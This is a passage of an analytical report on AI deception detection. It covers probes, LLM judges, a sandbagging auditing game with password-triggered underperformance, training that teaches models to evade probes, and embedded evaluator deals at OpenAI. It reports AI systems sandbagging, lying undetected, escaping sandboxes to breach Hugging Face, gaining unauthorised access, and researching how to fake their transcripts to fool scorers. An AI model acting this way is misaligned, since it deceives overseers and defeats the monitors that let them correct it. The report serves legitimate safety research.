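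On prompted lies, the better method depended on whether the model writes out its reasoning. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, Apollo's probe scored 0.84 and the judge 0.53. The judge could often identify wrong answers but probably couldn't tell lies from mistakes. On Qwen 3.6 27B, which writes out its reasoning, the probe again scored 0.84 but the judge scored 0.95.

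The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen models to lie about themselves. One keeps the user's gender secret, like a model that Cywiński and colleagues trained. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, which is some evidence that it believes the user is a woman. On these models, Apollo's probe fell to 0.52, the probe with the follow-up question to 0.65, and the unrelated questions to 0.50. The judge did best, at 0.82, but it could read the models' written reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the model's belief.

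The two probes failed for different reasons. Apollo's probe was still at chance when the researchers used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to produce the same lie about gender, so it had trouble with this type of lie. The other probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the fine-tuning seems to have caused its drop.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that reading a model's internal activity detected deception about as well as asking the model whether it had been truthful. They tested eight models that deny having a hidden goal. The median AUROC was 0.91 for a probe, 0.94 for an activation oracle and 0.91 for the model's own answer to "Did you respond truthfully?". At a 2% false-positive rate, the median recall was about 40% for all three.

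Some of the best detectors combine the two approaches. In Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition, the winner of the white-box track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its conversation. Al Zami and colleagues compared their published method with the 30 entries. Its average score would have ranked 16th, while an ordinary probe would have ranked 5th.

White-box access helps most clearly when neither the reply nor the written reasoning reveals the lie. On Liars' Bench, a judge was the best detector overall but couldn't detect false denials of knowledge. Current probes are often weak on such cases too, so developers have good reason to start with a judge for models that reason openly.

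### Models that fail tests on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. If a model sandbagged on a test for dangerous abilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging.

A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. Cedar did badly on many tasks unless its prompt began with a secret password. Oak did badly only on hacking exercises, and performed normally on those too if the list of tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. Both had learned to copy the answers of a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their mistakes looked natural. The other three models were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to cause false alarms.

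A separate blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts, and it classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each harmless model and concluded that the "only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The team also had deception probes, built with Apollo's recipe, which consistently gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. Taylor and colleagues judged them arguably the best method in this round, but the team understandably didn't trust them. The red team had guessed that double negatives and repeated answer options would set off the probes, and trained one sandbagger and one harmless model to write that way, which did cause false alarms. The probes also wrongly raised suspicion of another harmless model because the team had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations.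 The scores they gave Oak were no higher when it was sandbagging.

In a second round, the team could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct demonstration of a task, expecting a sandbagger to improve much more than an honest model. This exposed Cedar, but the team changed its verdict on Oak and finished with two of five models classified correctly. It ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking task, where the training would have raised the score by 35 percentage points. The training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because harmless models sometimes improved too.

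These results come from one blue team and a few artificial models, so they don't give reliable error rates. The rules also stopped the red team from training its models against the probes. Even so, the red team could make the probes fail with a couple of harmless habits.

### How much is an alarm worth?

Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 95 of the deceptive responses. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms:

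share of flags that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

This is useful as a first filter. At two minutes per response, a person would need about 33,000 hours to check everything and about 340 to check only the flagged responses. A second detector, run on the flagged responses, could reduce the work further. If it caught 90% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which may be wrong if, say, both wrongly flag fiction about criminals.

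A single flag is almost worthless as proof of deception, because more than 99% of flags are false. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500.

Real detectors often miss far more than 5% of cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified information on records of AI agents using tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, and the probe read the activations of a different model as that model processed the records, so the probe could detect signs of deception in the text but not what Gemini believed.

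The false-positive rate can also change with the subject. One detector that Al Zami and colleagues tested flagged 1% of ordinary replies but 95% of Llama's honest denials of knowledge at the same threshold.

The odds are different for an auditor judging a whole model. If one model in ten were deceptive and the detector's error rates applied to whole models, about 91% of flagged models would be deceptive. But asking a model more questions doesn't necessarily make the result more reliable, because errors can repeat. For example, a harmless model that uses double negatives could set off the probe on every question.

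### Who decides which examples are deceptive?

All these error rates depend on correct labels, and Smith and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the labels in existing tests.

One example from Smith and colleagues uses MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and assured the President that the site was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

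Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. A deception detector that didn't flag the statement would be right, but its result would be scored as an error on a benchmark designed on the assumption that the model's beliefs are fixed.

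Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, they are unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements.

Ordinary labelling errors add to the problem. *Did you lie?* used another model to check the harm-pressure choice dataset in Liars' Bench. That model disagreed with the answer marked correct for 34% of the responses labelled as lies, so some of those responses may have been correct.

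Most experiments ignore intent, but that doesn't solve this problem, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes. One approach, used in *Did you lie?*, is to test detectors on lies where the model's written reasoning reveals its belief. Labels based on that reasoning are fairly trustworthy for current models. But this approach favours detectors that read the reasoning, and it excludes lies where the model writes nothing incriminating, which are the ones safety researchers most need internal activity to detect.

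*Did you lie?* also suggests a less ambitious goal for detectors. It distinguishes the strong hope that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes from the weak hope that they help an auditor find bad behaviour. The weak hope requires labels only for behaviour. Cedar's password, for example, proved that Cedar was underperforming, whether or not it had any concept of sandbagging. This seems the most convincing reply, and it would justify using an imperfect probe alongside other tests, but not telling the public that a model has no hidden goal because a probe detected nothing.

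A detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but say nobody can currently test it. They see promise in studying agents that cheat on real tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Those cases are harder to interpret than a staged lie, but a detector that caught them would be useful even if the cheating turned out to be a habit rather than strategic deception.

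### Why this differs from catching hallucinations or harmful requests

A company that checks for hallucinations wants to know whether a statement is false or unsupported. In the refund example, it would want to catch both the lie and the honest mistake, and it could check either against the payment records. A filter for harmful requests classifies what the user is asking for, and a person can usually judge whether the filter was right by reading the same message.

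A deception detector may have to distinguish a lie from an honest reply with the same wording. Llama said in 190 identical replies that it didn't know the answer, but 78 of those replies were lies and 112 were honest. A customer who wanted the answer would find them all equally unhelpful. The difference matters much more to a developer who is deciding whether to believe what the model says about its own abilities.

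## Do probes keep working when a model is under pressure to defeat them?

Most of the error rates above come from experiments in which nothing was working against the detector. In use, a probe may face inputs unlike its training examples, users who try to evade it, and changes that training makes to the model it monitors.

### Three kinds of pressure

A probe trained on short English questions may be used on a forty-page contract in Portuguese. Its recall could fall sharply, as it did for many deception probes outside their training data, but nobody is pushing the model towards cases the probe gets wrong. The owner can label some contracts and retrain the probe.

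An outside user can look for those mistakes, for example by rewording a forbidden request until a filter lets it through. But the user can change only the input, not the model's weights or the probe. The user usually can't see the probe's score either, and the company can block an account that keeps triggering the probe.

Training is harder to withstand because it changes the weights that produce the activations, and because it involves far more attempts. When Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small open model on coding problems, it wrote 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. Suppose a developer adds a probe to a run like this by subtracting its score from the reward:

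reward = task score − λ × probe score

λ sets how heavily the probe counts. A model that lies can raise its reward by telling the truth, or by lying in a way that the probe scores as honest. Researchers have shown that training can teach a model to lower a probe's score while the behaviour continues. In this invented example, the model writes 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after, and the probe raises no false alarms:

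| | Lies | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| After training, if the model became honest | 11 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| After training, if it became evasive | 200 | 10 | 190 | 5% |

The number of flags falls from 180 to 10 either way, so a developer who looks only at the probe's output can't tell which model resulted from training.

### How to measure robustness

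Robustness is a detector's recall at a fixed false-positive rate, measured after the model has been under pressure to defeat it. Keeping that rate fixed may require moving the threshold. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 flags 90% of lies and 1% of honest answers, and training then lowers every score by 0.3. The probe appears to fail at the old threshold, but moving the threshold to 0.5 restores both rates. If training lowers only the scores of lies, moving the threshold can't restore both.

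Measuring recall also requires a way to find the true cases without the probe. Wong and colleagues got this by studying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. One of their tasks rewarded short biographies for the number of facts as well as for accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts. With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless validation examples, the probe caught 68% of the true cases in its own training data, but only about 30% of the invented facts that appeared during the model's training. Some of that drop may be due to unfamiliar inputs, because the probe was trained on other datasets.

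To separate the causes in the coding task, Wong and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. If the score is already low with the original model, the probe was already weak on answers of this kind. If it is low only with the trained model, training has changed the activations. The second case is more worrying because the change might also disable other interpretability tools, with no visible sign in the text.

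### When training with a lie detector produced honest models

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, FAR.AI, 2025) tests what happens when a lie detector helps decide which answers a model learns from. Its dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

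They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and used it in labelling the rest. The labels imitated raters who like a convincing lie. A lie that the probe missed was worth 2, the truth 1, and a lie that the probe caught −1. If the probe's recall is r and the model can't predict which lies the probe will miss, lying earns on average

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

This is higher than the reward for truth only when r is below one third. A probe that catches 57% of lies should therefore be more than enough to discourage lying, but a model trained with one lied in 93% of its answers because it had learned to tell the kind of lie the probe misses.

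| How the model learned | Probe's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before this training | – | 22% |
| By writing its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| By writing its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

Models that wrote their own answers and received rewards for them lied in most answers when the probe's recall was below about 70%. When recall was above 90%, they were mostly honest at all three model sizes. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall, probably because they had little chance to find lies the probe missed.

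A penalty for straying from a mostly honest reference model also helped. At about 70% recall, a stronger penalty reduced lying to close to zero, but with a weaker one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90%, a strong penalty, fixed answers where possible, and a separate monitor to check for adaptation.

A developer trying to save money could easily fail to meet the first of those conditions. The probe had a recall of about 68% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. Among 60,000 truthful answers, the looser threshold would send 600 to human reviewers unnecessarily, instead of 60. Choosing the stricter threshold to avoid those 540 reviews could be enough to produce a deceptive model instead of an honest one.

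In the study's main results, the probe read the original model's activations, even when it scored the trained model's answers. The trained model could evade the probe only by changing its words, so those results don't show what happens if its activations change too. It is also unclear how the results would carry over to frontier models. Detectors improved slightly with model size, but a more capable reward model, which learns the raters' preferences and passes them on in training, raised the recall needed for honesty from about 60% to about 75%.

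*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) reports that the team's newer research found surprisingly little adaptation to probes in models trained on tasks with checkable answers. Wong and colleagues did find adaptation in their coding task, where an ordinary penalty was enough to shift the model's activations. Because these results differ so much, nobody can say how common the problem would be in a developer's own training runs.

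### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to keep one probe out of training and use it only to check the finished model. Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a deceptive model, and the check rejects 90% of deceptive models and 2% of honest ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 deceptive and 490 honest ones pass, so about 9% of the passing models are deceptive. Discarding rejected models and training new ones doesn't raise that share, provided the runs are independent. Rewarding models for passing could raise it a lot, because training would then favour whatever the check misses.

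A held-out detector can still weaken if it shares flaws with the one used in training. Wong and colleagues saw this with language-model judges. Training against one judge lowered that judge's accuracy by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

Probes may also weaken when training uses no probe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a model to write fewer toxic replies, which are easier to label than deceptive ones. Held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.866 after training in which an ordinary text classifier picked the better answers, compared with 0.938 when a probe picked them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer low-scoring answers creates an incentive to preserve the features that the probe reads. They ran each experiment only once, on a model with a billion parameters, so the ranking could easily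 change.

Keeping a check separate from training also takes discipline. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors at Anthropic exposed some models' written reasoning to the training signal, and one error went unnoticed for a long time. A developer could make the same mistake with a probe.

Another option is to retrain the probe after the model has changed. Wehner and Fritz argue that this recovers most of the accuracy, but their results are mixed. After training in which one probe picked the answers, new probes scored 0.926, slightly below the old probes that had been held out of that training. When the probe's score was instead part of the training loss, new probes did better than the old ones. Retraining requires new examples with correct labels, which are hard to get for deception.

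It also matters when the developer retrains the probe. Retraining it after the model has been trained is only an attempt to read the model. But if the developer retrains it every few hundred steps during training and keeps penalising its score, this puts pressure on each new version of the signal and might produce a model that no simple probe can read.

Combining detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training, because random errors leave no pattern for the model to learn. Wehner and Fritz got an AUROC of 0.994 on held-out probes by training with ten probes instead of one. But all their probes used the same layer and the same kind of data, so they could miss the same things. Combining a probe with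 a judge that reads text would probably work better than combining two probes.

A more ambitious idea is to aim the probe at something the model needs for its task. FAR.AI's deception team calls internal representations "load-bearing". In its view, later training seldom builds new ones, and suppressing the old ones tends to make the model less capable. A model that tells a customer a consistent false story about a refund has to keep track of what really happened to the money, so it can't delete that information, but it may not need to keep it where the probe looks. The team acknowledges that a habit of answering "No" to "Are you misaligned?" might not require any record of the truth. A developer would also have to show that the probe reads what the model uses for the task.

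Developers can also reduce the pressure. Wong and colleagues found that when they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the activations no longer shifted away from the probe, although the model still learned to cheat in some runs. In a medical task where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, they combined this with easier problems and a more sensitive threshold. Cheating fell to the level of a model trained without that loophole, with a small loss in performance. The same approach reduced invented facts in biographies by only 9%, while an improved judge reduced them by 86.2%. The probes did worst where the cheating least resembled their training examples.

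### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the techniques used to find out how the model produced it, because people use those techniques to discover misbehaviour and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2022 that penalising detectable bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. If they are right, a developer that trains on its lie detector and fails to make the model honest is worse off than one that never tried, because the model still lies and the detector no longer catches it.

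The industry has a weaker version of this rule, which covers a model's written reasoning but not its activations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training a model's reasoning to "look nice".

One argument for training on a model's internals is that training on outputs rewards whatever looks good to the grader, so a model could learn to tell people what they already believe. Internals might show whether the model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it suspected a test. Goodfire compares training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, since developers choose the data and the objective but find out only afterwards what they have produced. It wants to use interpretability to guide training.

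In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw its own false claims, with probes supplying much of the reward. The full system, which also uses probes to find doubtful claims while the model writes, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Without probes running during writing, the model's answers improved by 10%. The researchers estimated that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with about $344,000 for a large model with web search to grade the same answers.

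To discourage evasion, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect the reward. After training, the probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations. They accept that more training might change this.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but describes a narrow exception. If a system stored beliefs and desires separately, an interpretability tool could read the beliefs while its signal changed only the desires. Training then couldn't directly distort what the tool reads. But if the system happened upon a deceptive plan that the tool didn't detect, the reward would still reinforce that plan. Language models don't have this separation,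 so for now the exception is a research idea.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can check the result by other means. Prasad and colleagues could, because a grader with web search can look up whether a claim is true. They would have seen it if the probe's score had improved while the facts got worse. Deception often can't be checked this way, so Mowshowitz's rule is much more convincing there. A reasonable policy would be to allow training on probes for things people can verify and to reserve deception probes for auditing. However, the two kinds of probe may not be fully separate. A hallucination probe and a lie detector could both depend on how the model represents truth, and training on one might damage the other.

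### Which pressure do buyers pay to resist?

Companies have a reason to pay for protection against outside users, because misuse leads to lawsuits and bad publicity. Developers already run probes to catch misuse, and a buyer can test a filter by hiring people to attack it and counting how often they succeed. In the jailbreaks research area of its 2025 call, however, Open Philanthropy was more interested in violations that occur when nobody is trying to cause them than in what an attacker could achieve.

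A bank that rents a model doesn't train it, so it has little reason to buy a probe that survives training. A developer does have a reason when customers can see the failure. If a coding model cheats on its tests, for example, customers will complain. Work on reward hacking therefore has some commercial value, and so does Goodfire's work on hallucinations.

Users don't complain about deception that gets past the detector. In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, raters liked undetected lies best, so a developer that judged its model by users' ratings could see them rise as its lie detector stopped working. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study, with support from Schmidt Sciences.

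## Does anyone now pay for this work?

Goodfire, the company behind Rakuten's detector for personal data, has made a business of interpretability. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the company's platform for studying a model and its training data, changing how the model behaves and monitoring it in use. Goodfire's researchers work on the platform with a small number of customers, and the company looks for teams that build high-stakes or frontier systems.

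Some of this work makes models more reliable. Rakuten's detector is a monitor, while Goodfire's hallucination project changed a model's behaviour by using probes as part of the training reward. Goodfire also works on debugging, and in June 2026 it published research on predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training.

Other customers want scientific discoveries. Prima Mente built a model of epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by reverse-engineering that model. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre.

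In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. The round is good evidence that investors expect customers to come, but weaker evidence of how much customers pay now, because Goodfire did not give its revenue in the announcement.

### Probes that catch misuse

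Developers run probes in their own products too, mainly to catch people who want help with something dangerous. A linear probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model already computes, while a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again.

Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2026 that their work had informed misuse-detection probes in public versions of Gemini. They tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs shifted from short to long. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a judge gave the best accuracy and took little compute.

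Anthropic's researchers described a similar arrangement for Claude that month. A probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system cost about one-fortieth as much to run as a separate classifier that checked every exchange.

Invented prices show where such a saving could come from. Suppose the separate classifier costs 20 cents per 1,000 exchanges, the probe costs 0.1 cents, and the probe passes on 2% of exchanges:

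cost per 1,000 exchanges = 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.5 cents

This is 40 times cheaper than running the classifier on every exchange. If the probe sent 20% of exchanges to the classifier, the cost would be 4.1 cents, which is only about five times cheaper. So a developer has a direct financial reason to lower the probe's false-positive rate.

### What carries over to the four problems

Much of the engineering done for commercial interpretability is also useful for safety work. Like a commercial probe, a deception probe could screen every reply with little compute and leave the doubtful ones to a judge, and it would have to work on long inputs. In February 2026 Goodfire described how it records activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Anyone studying a model of that size with white-box methods needs to be able to do the same.

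The labels are harder to reuse. A person can read a request for malware and decide whether it is harmful, so a developer can collect thousands of reliable examples. Researchers still lack a comparable set of examples for deception.

Scientific discovery comes closest to eliciting latent knowledge, because the model has learned something that no person knew. But a medical researcher can test a proposed biomarker on new patients, while the vault owner in Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment has no comparable way to check the reporter's answer about the diamond.

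Goodfire lists no product that searches for a model's lasting objectives. Its customers know what they want a model to do, and they pay to bring the model's behaviour closer to that. Misuse probes have to withstand attacks by users, but not pressure from training. Outside customers are therefore helping to pay for tools that safety researchers can use, but someone else would have to fund research on the questions about belief, intent and training pressure.

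### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

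These incidents gave developers a practical reason to ask what their models had been doing and why. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models themselves, which reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them and were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security can keep a model off the internet, but it won't explain why the model was willing to misuse the connection.

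The investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on text. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board. The agents had looked into how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better attempts.

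Henry found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report, and OpenAI's 51-page report doesn't contain them either. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. Someone at OpenAI may have examined the model's internals at some point, but neither report mentions it.

OpenAI's account of the breach suggests a simpler remedy than interpretability. The company says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't running at the time. A company with this problem should first turn on the monitor it already has. The faked transcripts are a better argument for reading a model's internals, because a model that can edit the record of what it did can weaken any monitor that depends on that record.

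### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

OpenAI has looked for help with interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire during the summer about a possible acquisition or partnership. At the time, according to the article, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

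A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February and several times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety and security in 2026. But a grant pays for research, whereas the purchase price would have gone mostly to Goodfire's shareholders in exchange for the company's staff, technology and any future profits.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes reporting that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. If Goodfire had accepted, OpenAI would have gained a large interpretability team, and other developers might have lost a supplier. We also can't infer from the price how much OpenAI would pay for a deception detector, because Goodfire's tools and Cammarata's work on neurons could help with ordinary training problems as well.

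### Four outside assessors

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for slower, more carefully paced development, starting with embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer. On September 12, Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these promises but warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

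OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had worked with outside testers before. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists evaluations of GPT-5 for deception, scheming and attempts to subvert oversight. In July 2026 Apollo Research also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research* page. So OpenAI wanted outside evidence about deception before the summer's incidents, although the new agreements give assessors a closer view of training and internal use.

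| Assessor | What it will study | Closest of the four problems |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Deception, goals and plans |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training runs, and how to fix faults | Depends on the fault |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, and later how well its monitors work | Deception, robust detectors |
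| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Deception |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, the longest such stay whose length is public. They will check whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI will supply unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records from its monitors.

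In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If a model learned to hide its behaviour partway through training, versions saved along the way might show when that happened.

Goodfire is the assessor that will concentrate on model internals. Mowshowitz quotes a description that gives its main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" and its main audience as OpenAI's own researchers. He thought this looked a lot like contract work. If OpenAI pays for it, Goodfire has a developer as a customer for interpretability, and it helps build models as well as checking them independently.

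METR's first task depends least on any particular theory of what might go wrong. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would evaluate the monitors.

#### Who is paid and what may be published

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms for a six-week assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Donors or Transluce's other income must therefore cover the assessors' time. This shouldn't count as a purchase, even though OpenAI clearly wants the work.

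Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety and security will receive the full version.

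That restriction matters because the main model in July's Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. If Transluce found the same fault in another such model, the committee would learn of it, but the public and rival developers might not, and those developers could be about to make the same mistake.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells them something important, the assessors can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it, and explain how this limits their conclusions.

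Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable when a report would tell attackers about an unfixed security hole, but it is harder to justify for a finding about a model's honesty that nobody could exploit.

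#### Complaints about access

Critics said that the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have a very narrow scope, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

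OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive models and tools.

Transluce can read raw written reasoning and at least one unreleased model's outputs, which outsiders seldom can. But Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce itself says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but thought it had not kept Altman's promise.

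Duration is another limit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks, although the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. A short assessment may be suitable for reviewing existing tests, but it is much less suitable for finding a lasting objective, because researchers may need to build a new method and then check that it works.

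### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Developers' spending on their own researchers is harder to see than a contract, but their teams have explained what they now want from the work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, before the summer incidents, because progress had been disappointing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's approach, which is to start from a safety problem, pick a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first.

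The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's existing tests had found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations and ran the tests again, the rate rose to about 8%.

The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment. The work was immediately useful to Anthropic, because a developer can't sensibly decide whether to release a model that behaves differently in tests than in use. It was also about a concealed tendency, so "near-term" work can still bear on deception.

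According to the same post, some problems have only very poor stand-in tasks on current models, and the team thinks it is usually best to wait and study them when models are more capable. This is sensible advice for a team that wants feedback on its research, but the hardest version of the latent knowledge problem is one of these problems, since researchers have no answers against which to score a method. If every developer followed the advice, nobody would be working on that problem when it became urgent.

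The post also gives an example of how a stand-in task can mislead. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching a model that openly writes "I should lie now", but miss real strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for flaws in its own tasks and replace those that no longer track the real goal. Engels and Nanda, who co-wrote the post, later studied with Wong how models adapt to probes during training, so the pragmatic approach has not excluded work on the robustness problem.

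*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a broader objection. Interpretability methods have drawbacks that black-box methods don't, yet researchers now judge them by whether they beat black-box methods on practical tasks. The methods that survive may be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The paper argues that natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

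That objection is strongest for basic research whose benefits may take years to appear, but it seems less convincing for a detector that a developer is about to rely on. If a judge that reads text catches more deception than a probe does, the developer should use the judge, however much researchers have learned from the probe.

### Anthropic's December shift

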